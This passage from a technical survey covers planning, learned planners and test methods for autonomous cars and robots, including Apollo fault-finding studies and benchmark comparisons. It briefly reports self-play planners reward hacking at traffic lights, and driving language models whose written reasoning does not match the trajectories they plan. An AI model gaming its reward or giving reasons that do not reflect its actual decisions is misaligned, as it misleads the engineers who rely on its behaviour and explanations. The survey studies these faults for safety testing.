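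The complete set of 44 rules has 17 defaults and 27 exceptions. In a simulated mission, the robot's position estimate became too imprecise during its second filming run, so the program cancelled the run and sent the robot home. Reasoning and planning together took less than a tenth of a second per round. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues report only simulations, so these results show that the method is fast enough, but not how well it would work with real sensors at sea.

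The rules are easier to read than a diagram full of arrows, and an engineer can add an exception without redrawing the rest, but someone still has to think of each exception. It also matters which action is the default. Suppose Cruise had written "pull over after a side collision, unless someone is under the car". The software had not identified anyone under the car, so the exception would not have applied. The opposite default, "stay still after a collision, unless the area around and under the car is known to be clear", would have kept the car in place even with the same faulty tracking, but it would also have blocked more streets.

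Contingency planning prepares for several outcomes in advance by producing a tree of actions with a branch for each thing the machine might observe. Behind the van, a car could plan to edge out until it can see the oncoming lane, then pass if the lane is clear and pull back if it isn't. The size of the tree is a problem, because five observations with three possible results each already give 243 branches. Vilchis-Medina and colleagues add that such planners usually deal with uncertainty about how to reach one goal and don't decide when to give up that goal for another.

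Talos had a simple version of this protection. Each branch in its tree of possible paths ended where Talos could stop, so that it could switch to another branch if the chosen path became unsafe. The protection failed when Skynet, which the software had treated as a fixed object, moved and left no safe branch.

### Searching robot plans for unhandled failures

An engineer can also look for gaps in the fallbacks before the robot runs. Household robots often follow hand-written plans in which each action can report a failure, such as a gripper closing on nothing. Code called a handler catches the report and responds, perhaps by trying the action again. If it can't solve the problem, it passes the failure up to a handler in a higher-level plan. A failure that no handler catches usually stops the whole plan. Simulations often miss these gaps because some failures happen only occasionally.

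In *Symbolic Fault Injection for Plan-based Robotics*, Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler (2022) searched for failures that a robot's plan doesn't handle. They assumed that any basic action may fail at any time in any of its known ways. Their program replaces the action's result with an unknown number. For grasping, 1 means the gripper could not reach the object, 2 means it closed on nothing, and any other value means success. The program follows all three outcomes through the rest of the plan, splits again at the next action, and reports every failure that reaches the plan's top level without being handled.

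Tests of eight high-level plans for fetching and delivering objects found unhandled failures in all eight. The plans were built from 17 basic actions, which together had 13 types of failure. Some of the unhandled failures would have been easy to find by reading the code, because the plan had no handler for them. Others appeared only when an action inside a handler also failed, as when a robot drops a cup and then fails to reach the place where it was going to stand to pick it up.

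The largest plan, for transporting an object, had 59,161 paths and took 568 seconds to check, while each of the others took less than a minute. The program saved time by detecting when two paths led to the same state and following only one of them. Without this step, the number of paths in the delivery plan rose from 373 to 47,185, and the program could not finish checking the two largest plans within an hour.

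Meywerk and colleagues describe the method as complete, meaning that it either lists every unhandled failure or proves that there are none. This guarantee covers only the failure types the engineers listed for each action. The method also needs some manual preparation, and because it allows every combination of failures, it may report combinations that could never occur in a real kitchen.

It also cannot determine whether a handler's reaction is sensible. A handler that made a robot drive away while its arm was caught in a cupboard door would pass, as long as it raised no further failure. Cruise's software would also have passed in the first seconds after the impact, because it detected the collision, selected a reaction from its rules and began to carry it out.

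## Learned planners, in which knowledge and inference cannot be separated

In 2005, the LAAS group advised engineers against using machine learning in critical systems. The group's classification of faults depends on separating what a machine takes as true from how it reasons, and the two can't be separated in a trained neural network.

Practice has since moved toward learned planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) notes that researchers now widely consider hand-written planners outdated. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners on the map of a real city where they aim to deploy them. At Waymo, even the monitor that checks the main driving software relies on AI.

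### Training by imitation and by reward

The simplest way to train a planner is to have it copy people, a method called behaviour cloning. Engineers cut recordings of human driving into examples that each pair a situation with what the driver did next. The network computes a trajectory from the situation and a long list of numbers called weights. A training program measures how far that trajectory is from the driver's, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this over many examples.

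*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a very small planner of this kind, PDM-Open. It takes the centre line of the route for the next 120 metres and the car's own motion over the last two seconds, and outputs a position for every half-second of the next eight seconds. It learned from about 177,000 examples, and its two main layers contain roughly 790,000 weights.

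Reinforcement learning can train a planner without recordings of drivers. The planner drives in a simulator that awards points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and the training program makes the planner more likely to repeat choices that led to high totals. In self-play, copies of the planner also drive the other cars, so those cars drive better as the planner improves (*TerraZero*, 2026). But *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained among up to ten copies of itself did about as well on average as one trained without them.

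Neither method produces a list of facts or a separate procedure for using them. If PDM-Open slows down before a bend, all its weights together produce that decision. The same weights also store whatever the network has learned about bends, so an engineer can't look up that knowledge or correct one error in it without risking a change in how the car behaves elsewhere.

Learned planners are also harder to reuse. NASA could plan to reuse the Remote Agent's engines on another spacecraft by writing new models. To adapt a learned planner to another city, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains it against copies of itself in a simulator built from that city's map. This avoids collecting new recordings of human driving, but the extra training changes the weights, so the test results from the first city are for an earlier version of the planner.

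### How copying errors accumulate

Suppose a planner makes H decisions on a trip. In situations like those in the recordings, it makes a wrong choice with probability ε, and each bad step adds one penalty point. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected penalty would be εH. But a mistake may take the car somewhere the human driver never went, such as 20 centimetres from the van's mirror, and the recordings contain no example of how to steer back. In the worst case, every later step is bad too.

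The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. It then costs at most H − t + 1 points, one for that step and one for each step after it. Adding this up over all the steps gives

ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of H. For 80 decisions and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 3.24 bad steps, compared with 0.08 if mistakes stayed isolated. Doubling the trip to 160 decisions raises the bound to 12.88, almost four times as much.

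Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell established a bound of this form in 2010 and, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), showed that it can't be improved for behaviour cloning. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for tasks with no fixed end. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, error grows with the square of the horizon for any method that learns only from demonstrations, and that letting the learner ask the expert questions doesn't improve this worst case. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can even grow exponentially, however long the demonstrations are.

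These are worst cases. On a wide, quiet road, a car that drifts slightly can usually recover, and the total error stays closer to εH. Engineers also add artificial examples that move the recorded car off its path and show the network how to return. This helps, but *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that neither such examples nor training in a simulator fully prepared planners for situations their own mistakes had created.

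### Learning from the wrong cue

A planner can copy drivers accurately for the wrong reason. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a tenth of a second ago, so repeating the last action predicts most of a recording correctly. A planner that learned this could stay behind the van after the cyclist had passed, because it was already standing still. Researchers call this causal confusion and the misleading cue a shortcut. Look lists three known shortcuts: copying the driver's previous action, relying on the car's own speed and motion, and relying on the navigation system's target point.

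Dauner and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested a version of PDM-Open that did not receive the centre line as an input. When they added two seconds of the vehicle's past motion to its inputs, its score for predicting the human driver rose from 69 to 72, but its score for driving in a simulator with reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how well a planner can drive using only shortcuts. They used about 50,000 samples of recorded driving to train language models that accept images. One version received camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route, and it wrote out its reasoning before planning. It scored 92.38 out of 100 in simulated driving with a three-second planning horizon. A version that received only the text and did not write out its reasoning scored 92.54. Removing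 the text from the first version reduced the score to 79.19.

Song and colleagues also added to the text a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car, even though the camera images contradicted the text. The scores also reveal a weakness in the test scenarios. A planner that can't see other road users scored above 92, so few scenarios can have depended on reacting to them.

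### Missing events and faulty rewards

Recordings contain few dangerous moments. The nuPlan dataset, which the driverless-car company Motional released for research on planners, has 1,300 hours of driving. An event that a driver encounters once in 10,000 hours has about a 12% chance of appearing in a dataset of that size. Even if it appears, one example among 177,000 has little influence on the weights, because the training program adjusts them to reduce the average error.

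Engineers can give rare situations more influence. Song and colleagues sampled each type of scenario in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a type with 100 times as many recordings as another supplied only ten times as many samples. Sampling cannot supply events that nobody recorded. A simulator can generate such events, but only those its designers thought to include.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a reward that somebody has to write. Sisask and colleagues found that their self-play planners scored below GIGAFLOW, the best-known planner trained in this way, on two benchmarks. They traced the gap to failures at stop signs, where the planners had no incentive to stop, and at traffic lights, where they engaged in reward hacking, which means collecting points in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a reward that deducted points only for crossing the stop line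 on red would let a car avoid the light by cutting across a petrol station.

In the LAAS classification, this is a fault in the decision criteria, like the badly chosen weights in Skynet's cost formula. Skynet's engineers could read and change those weights in the finished vehicle, but a finished learned planner does not contain its reward. An engineer who finds bad behavior in the planner usually has to correct the reward and retrain the planner.

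Planners that practise only with copies of themselves may also develop habits that other drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such planners may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To prevent this, it adds a reward for behaviour that is likely according to a model trained on human driving.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive regardless of what the planner does, and measures how far each planned trajectory is from the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the planner must plan its next move from the resulting situation. Open-loop tests hide compounding error because each example starts where the human driver was. They also penalise reasonable differences from the human's driving. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, a plan to pass it safely would score badly.

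Dauner and colleagues compared both kinds of test on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, each a 15-second simulation. Scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test, the surrounding cars reacted to the planner's car.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
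| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |

The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following another car along a lane:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and d is the safety margin. An engineer sets a and δ by hand. On an empty road the last term disappears, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows until the car brakes.

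PDM-Closed applies this formula with five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories for four seconds each, and picks the best-scoring one. If that trajectory would cause a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. A hybrid of this planner and a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition. In the version that Dauner and colleagues describe in detail, the learned part adjusts only positions more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller ignores when it moves the car. The learned part therefore improved the open-loop score without affecting the driving.

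The result was a reason not to judge planners by open-loop tests, but several conditions favoured the rule-based planners. All the planners received exact positions of other road users and a correct map. PDM-Closed chose its trajectories with a scoring function similar to the benchmark's. The surrounding cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledged that this might give an unfair advantage to a planner based on the same formula. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with ones controlled by a learned model, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher.

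### Closed-loop results in 2026

By April 2026, a purely learned planner had outperformed PDM-Closed even with the original traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compared published planners on the same 1,118 scenarios and on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, including some with construction zones, jaywalkers and crashed cars.

| Planner | Type | Standard scenarios | Unusual scenarios |
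|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| FlowDrive, hybrid version | Learned, with later processing | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid FlowDrive and PDM-Closed, with a shared check | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The two planners trained by imitation still scored well below the rule-based planner. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly observes that such planners often adhere poorly to safety constraints. However, engineers can leave a situation out of the rules as easily as out of the recordings, and the rule-based planner also lost more than half its score on the unusual scenarios. PDM-Closed and the hybrid FlowDrive both scored zero on all ten scenarios with crashed cars.

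These tests still give planners perfect information about their surroundings. To remove that advantage, Look used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, and UniAD, a network with separate but jointly trained stages for perception, prediction and planning. He kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners. Nine scored higher than the original, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

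UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and he couldn't tell which part of the system was responsible. The textbook planner had the largest advantage with parked and oncoming cars. It had no advantage with cars that swerved into its path, because UniAD didn't forecast the swerve.

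The experiment shows that UniAD's planner is weak, but other learned planners may be better. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may have made it easier for the textbook planners to go round parked cars. The method is useful whichever planner scores higher, because it can separate some planning faults from perception faults inside a network. It only works with networks that, like UniAD, produce a readable list of objects and forecasts before planning.

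### Planners that give reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene, such as "the cyclist is approaching, so wait behind the van", and then produces a trajectory. If the text determined the trajectory, an engineer could inspect the model's reasoning much as Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher inspect the beliefs and intentions of a rational agent.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in four models. They first compared the direction each model stated in its text with the side on which its trajectory ended. AutoVLA, a research model, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly below the half expected by chance. Its "left"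 and "right" trajectories ended a median of one centimetre apart.

The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because some of the sentences describe small movements, such as a nudge to the left round an obstacle. On a road that bends right, a car can make that nudge and still end up to the right of where it started.

Manalu and colleagues then changed the text and had each model produce a new trajectory. To account for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras. By this measure, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision shifted its trajectory 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text or replacing it with meaningless filler affected AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, much more than changing its meaning did. So although AutoVLA's text and trajectory usually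 agree, what the text says seems to have little influence on the trajectory. They may agree because both follow from the same images.

In a third test, the group edited out the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the models' stated reasons do depend on what the cameras show. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one Alpamayo-1.5 example, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the trajectory stayed about the same.

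Song and colleagues found a similar disconnect in the models they trained themselves. Replacing the decision in the generated reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered the driving score only from 92.38 to 92.17. When they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the input text, in every sample the model they inspected wrote a correct argument for one direction but planned to move in the other.

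A model can also give good answers about a scene without planning well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the recorded trajectory (−0.1), but with only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

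The same benchmark has 1,000 cases in which a change to the scene should alter the plan. The reference trajectories are synthetic, because nobody can record what a driver would have done. UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate model on real recordings, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres when the question described a change such as a light turning red. Some other models kept to their original plan, swerved wildly or stopped.

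General-purpose language models also produce unsafe plans when they haven't been trained to drive. In Song and colleagues' tests, 9.87% of such a model's three-second plans led to a collision, compared with 2.15% after training.

In robots, language models more often produce a list of steps. Asked to take a tray to the ward, a model might list "go to the kitchen, pick up the tray, go to the ward, put down the tray", with each step naming a skill the robot is supposed to have. The model builds the list from patterns in its training text and may not check whether each step is possible. It can name a skill the robot lacks or leave out a necessary step, such as folding the arm before driving. Because the list is itself the plan, a plan validator can check it. But an engineer must first write the domain model that the validator needs, and learned planners were partly meant to avoid that work.

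### Grounds for confidence in a network

Engineers can estimate a network's uncertainty by training several copies from different starting weights and comparing their plans. If four copies wait behind the van and one passes it, the disagreement is a reason for caution. But the copies learned from the same recordings and may share shortcuts. If none of the recordings included smoke, all five may plan to drive into it. Engineers can also check whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but for rare situations they have too few examples to do this reliably.

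Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data. A typical detector compares the network's internal values for a new scene with those for the training scenes and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. At ten checks a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Reducing this to one false alarm every three hours or so requires a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, and raising the threshold enough to achieve that also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes.

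An alarm that detects unfamiliar scenes doesn't reliably detect danger. It may go off for a van painted with purple stripes, even though the autonomous vehicle can pass it safely. It may also miss an oncoming car that is about to swerve across the road, because that car looks like any other until it turns.

In network verification, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Suppose a tiny network computes a braking command from one number, x, between 0 and 2. It has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and outputs the first minus the second. The engineer wants to prove that the command is never negative.

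A fast method calculates the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method gives an output range of −1 to 2. The true output is always between 0 and 1, but this wider range can't prove the property. An exact method considers whether each unit is on or off, which gives at most four combinations here. The 1,024 units in PDM-Open's two hidden layers have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, a number with 309 digits. Verification programs can rule out most combinations without examining them, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

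Useful requirements for a learned planner are also hard to state precisely. An engineer can require that a slight change in brightness not alter the plan, and a program may be able to prove that the network meets this requirement for one image. The requirement to brake for a child is harder to state, because nobody can define mathematically which camera images contain a child. Testers can search for scenarios in which the network fails, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

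Hybrid designs put explicit rules around the network. In Mosaic, PDM-Closed and the hybrid planner FlowDrive each propose a trajectory. Mosaic assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, and rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds. Another set of rules scores the remaining proposals for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the best one. If both proposals are rejected, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

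| Configuration | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive, hybrid version, with its original check | 25 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 |
| FlowDrive, hybrid version, with the shared check | 15 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 |

The shared check accounts for the fall in collisions, since adding a second planner made no clear difference once the check was in place. Part of the gain came from stricter settings, as the original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard. The second planner was still useful because it often produced an acceptable plan when the first did not. FlowDrive's proposals failed the check in 0.37% of time steps and PDM-Closed's in 0.45%, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the car seldom had to make an emergency stop.

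Because the system records which proposal it rejected and why, an engineer can trace that part of the decision even though how the network produced its proposal remains hidden. But the check relies on knowledge that can itself be wrong. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions and attributed 12 to flaws in the benchmark. The other four came from noisy detections and from the assumption that other road users keep a constant speed and direction.

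## Testing decisions, and telling a wrong one from a right one

Le Large and colleagues had to examine Mosaic's remaining collisions one by one because a simulator can detect that two cars touched but not whose decision was wrong. Many bad decisions don't end in a collision. A tester also can't compare each plan with one expected answer, since several plans may be acceptable. This is called the oracle problem. To solve it, the tester needs a rule that accepts every reasonable plan and rejects the rest, and writing such a rule can be almost as hard as writing the planner.

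*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of wrong test verdict. A false rejection fails a planner in a situation that no planner could have handled, and a false acceptance passes a planner on a test that didn't require it to perform well.

Li and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a car that joins a main road while another car approaches the same merge point. Suppose both cars drive at the same steady speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. They then collide only if their starting distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the tester picks each distance at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores all other traffic will pass 81% of the tests. They therefore want testers to set up each test so that the car fails unless it changes its speed.

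### Substitutes for a right answer

The simplest substitute is a list of rules that every acceptable plan must follow. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used three such rules to test the planner in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The car must not hit anything, must not stand still beyond a time limit unless it is parking, and must either reach its destination in time or complete an emergency stop or pull-over when ordered to. Without the last two rules, a planner could pass by never setting off. But someone has to choose the time limits. A one-minute limit on standing still would fail a car that properly waits longer than that at a level crossing, while a ten-minute limit would let a car block a street for nine minutes and still pass.

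An engineer can also derive the checks from the planner's domain model. Martin Feather and Ben Smith did this for the Remote Agent, generating an oracle from the planner's constraints. Like a plan validator, such an oracle misses any precondition the model leaves out.

Traffic laws give testers rules that the planner's developers didn't write. Testers can express these rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, never, or until something else happens. For example, whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car must stay behind the line until the light changes. A program can then check a recorded drive against the rule. According to Li and colleagues, most test methods ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Priority rules are harder to check because the program needs data on which lanes cross and who has right of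 way, which simulators often don't provide.

Comparing the software's decisions with a human driver's has the same drawback as open-loop tests, because the recorded driver chose only one of several acceptable options. People can instead watch the finished drive and judge it, but this is slow and they may disagree. Some researchers now use language models to determine who was at fault, but Li and colleagues note that the answers sometimes differ from human judgments.

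### A metamorphic test from input to verdict

A metamorphic test lets a tester check a planner without knowing which plan is right. The tester runs the planner twice, changing something between the runs, and checks that the two decisions are related as they should be. If the change was harmless, the decision should stay the same.

In their study of over-cautious planners, Wan and colleagues report a fault in Apollo 5.0 that shows how this works. In the first run, a car 2.11 metres wide drives along an empty lane 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for a city street. For the second run, the tester places a cardboard box against the outside of each lane edge. The boxes should not change Apollo's decision from driving to stopping. Apollo reaches its second decision as follows.

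1. It starts with the edges of the lane, which are 2.7 metres apart.
2. It adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to the left box, which moves the left limit of the drivable space inwards by 0.4 metres.
3. It does the same on the right, so 1.9 metres remain.
4. It compares 1.9 metres with the car's width of 2.11 metres, concludes that something is blocking the lane, and stops.

The planner fails because its decision has changed. On a single-lane road, the car would stay there until somebody moved the boxes. With only one box, 2.3 metres would remain and the car would drive on, so a tester who tried one box at a time would miss the fault.

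The verdict depends on judging the boxes harmless. In the middle of the lane, the car would pass each box with about 30 centimetres to spare, and a cautious engineer might want more. Wan and colleagues based their rules on common driving norms, including one that a vehicle should never block normal traffic. The car could slow down for the boxes without breaking that norm, but it could not stop permanently.

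Other relations require the decision to change. If the tester moves a pedestrian from the pavement onto a crossing, an approaching car should slow down. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules. Three specialists rated how well each relation matched its rule. Testers can also use relations to check other tests. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how Han and Zhou used them to separate genuine faults from false alarms in automatically generated scenarios.

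A metamorphic test cannot detect a mistake that the planner makes in both runs. A car that refuses to move with or without the boxes passes the test, so somebody has to check first that the original decision was good.

### Searching for scenarios

A tester can place two boxes by hand, but most traffic scenarios have more to vary. If another car cuts in, the tester can vary that car's position, speed and acceleration, and when and how sharply it changes lane. The tester can also vary the tested car's speed, the width of the lane and the grip of the road. With ten values for each of these eight parameters, there are 100 million possible scenarios. At 30 seconds each, one computer would need about 95 years to run them all. Adding a second vehicle with four parameters of its own would multiply the number of scenarios by 10,000.

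A grid can also miss a fault. Apollo stops only if the boxes are within about 10 centimetres of the lane, so a grid with boxes at 20, 40 and 60 centimetres would not detect it.

Fuzzers of driving planners therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. A typical fuzzer starts with ordinary scenarios, changes them at random, runs them, and scores how close each came to trouble. It keeps the ones that came closest and repeats the process. Kim and colleagues' score combines the average distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the centre of the lane, and the angle between the car and the lane.

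Scores based on the car's movement are less useful for finding needless stops, because the car may drive normally until it stops. Wan and colleagues' fuzzer, PlanFuzz, also used values from inside the planner. With both boxes 30 centimetres from the lane, Apollo calculates a drivable space of 2.5 metres, 39 centimetres more than the car needs. With the boxes 20 centimetres away, that margin falls to 19 centimetres. The car drives past in both cases, but the fuzzer can use the shrinking margin to work out which way to move the boxes. When the group replaced parts of PlanFuzz's design with simpler alternatives, the searches either took more than 3.5 times as long on average or failed.

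### Three experiments on driving planners

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) used metamorphic tests in *Decictor* to find cases where a harmless change made Apollo choose a worse path. Their results, like those of the other two groups, depend heavily on what each group counted.

| Study | Planners tested | Size of the search | Problems found | Check on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Three, from Apollo and Autoware | 11,912 starting scenarios | 9 flaws in the code | No false alarms, according to the group's manual check |
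| Cheng and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | Six starting scenarios, ten four-hour searches each | 63.9 worse paths, on average, across the six scenarios | The group unanimously confirmed 38.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | 20,635 tests | 520 hazardous behaviours with 15 causes | The group repaired four causes |

Wan and colleagues found nine flaws across all three planners. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In one case, bicycles parked off the road kept a car from crossing an empty junction. In another, a car gave up a lane change it needed because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes. The count doesn't measure how often ordinary clutter would trigger these flaws on a real street.

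Cheng and colleagues added traffic cones and vehicles only where they should not interfere with the path Apollo had originally taken. When they replayed the original path in the changed scenarios, the car could still complete it in 97.9% of cases. To compare two paths, they split the map into 2-metre squares and divided the number of squares both paths crossed by the number at least one path crossed. They flagged any result of 0.6 or less. For example, if each path crosses 40 squares and they share 28, the result is 28/52, or 0.54.

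The authors then judged the flagged paths themselves and confirmed about 61% of them. A single dissenting author was enough to exclude a case, so some of the other 39% may also have been real faults. They confirmed all the cases in the lane-following scenario, but only 1.1 of 5.8 in another. Without this review, the automatic comparison would have overstated the number of clear faults.

Kim and colleagues used one other vehicle per scenario, travelling in the same direction as the tested car. Of the 520 hazardous behaviours, 156 had causes that led only to the car standing still for too long, and 22 had causes that led only to collisions. One standstill happened because Apollo allowed a change between two 3.5-metre lanes only if their centres were less than 3.8 metres apart. On this road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car could not reach its destination lane, and Apollo gave no warning.

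Another came from the way Apollo handles stop signs. Apollo places an imaginary wall in front of the car and must be in stop-sign mode to remove it when the car may go. If the software recalculated the route after the front of the car had crossed the stop line, it switched to lane-following mode and never removed the wall.

The best evidence that these faults were in the planner is that the problems disappeared in tests after the repairs. The four repaired causes account for 186 of the 520 behaviours. For the rest, the diagnosis depends on the group's reading of the logs. In one kind of collision, perception didn't reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. The car could still have stopped in time, but the planner's adjustments for a comfortable ride kept it from braking fully.

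*MoDitector* (2025) attributes a failure to a module only if that module made errors and every other module worked correctly throughout. By that standard, this collision wouldn't count as the planner's fault alone. The standard also requires an oracle for every module, so testers must solve the oracle problem for each one.

In other studies, many of the reported crashes weren't the tested car's fault. According to an analysis cited by Li and colleagues, other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer, an earlier fuzzer. For *DriveFuzz*, the figure was 10 out of 31. In a test that placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, those vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes. Repeats also inflate the counts. The tool DoppelTest produced 52 crash scenarios, only four of which were distinct.

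Simulated vehicles that follow fixed paths make false rejection more likely. *PlannerForge* (2026), which uses language models to create and modify test scenarios, has other road users follow fixed paths regardless of what the tested car does. If the car brakes for a child, the vehicle behind may drive into it, though a human driver would have stopped. Li and colleagues accept fixed paths only where the other vehicles have priority and obey the traffic rules, so that the tested car is responsible for giving way.

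### From counts to rates

Kim and colleagues' search found hazardous behaviour in 2.5% of its tests, but Apollo's failure rate on the road could be far lower because the search focused on scenarios likely to cause trouble. An unbiased estimate must account for how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. If testers simply sample scenarios at those frequencies, nearly every run is uneventful.

In importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real traffic, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a cyclist swerves in one encounter in 1,000, and the planner causes a collision in 2% of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is one collision in 50,000 encounters, so 10,000 runs at natural frequencies would probably contain none. If the tester makes the cyclist swerve in half of the 10,000 runs, about 100 will end in a collision.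 Swerves are now 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each collision counts as 1/500 of a collision. The estimated rate is 100/500 divided by 10,000, which is again one in 50,000.

In general, for N runs,

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the real probability of its scenario, and q(xᵢ) is the probability with which the tester sampled it. The estimate is unbiased if p is correct and the tester gives every scenario that could fail some chance of being chosen. If cyclists really swerve twice as often as the tester believes, the true rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't correct it.

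Subset simulation splits a rare event into stages that are each more common. Suppose one run in ten brings the car within 2 metres of a cyclist, one in ten of those brings it within 1 metre, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The overall collision rate is then one in 1,000. The tester generates new runs from those that reached each stage, so each step only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

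Published scores often lack such corrections. The Carla Leaderboard, which ranks driving systems in a popular simulator, adds up failures from easy, difficult and impossible situations without relating that mix to the one found in real traffic. An analysis that Li and colleagues cite found that the tested car was not at fault in 25 of 104 crashes on the leaderboard.

### Commands at the wrong moment

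A sensible command can be dangerous at the wrong time. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested how well the functional layer of Dala, a LAAS rover, protects itself against such commands. The layers above it work with a simplified picture of the robot and may send a command that conflicts with what the robot is doing, such as an order to drive fast while its arm is extended. The functional layer should refuse the command or interrupt the conflicting activity. The experiment therefore tested a defence against bad decisions and did not test the planner that makes them.

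The group began with a valid script in which the rover drives to set positions, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They created 300 variants of it by randomly deleting, adding or reordering commands. The executive rejected seven as obviously faulty, and the group ran the other 293 on a simulated rover with three versions of the functional layer. The runs took about 25 hours. A program then checked the recorded commands and replies against 21 safety properties, such as the rule that an activity may start only after certain others have finished.

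The program looked for dangerous commands that the layer had carried out and for harmless ones that it had blocked. Without the second check, a layer that refused every command would have got a perfect score.

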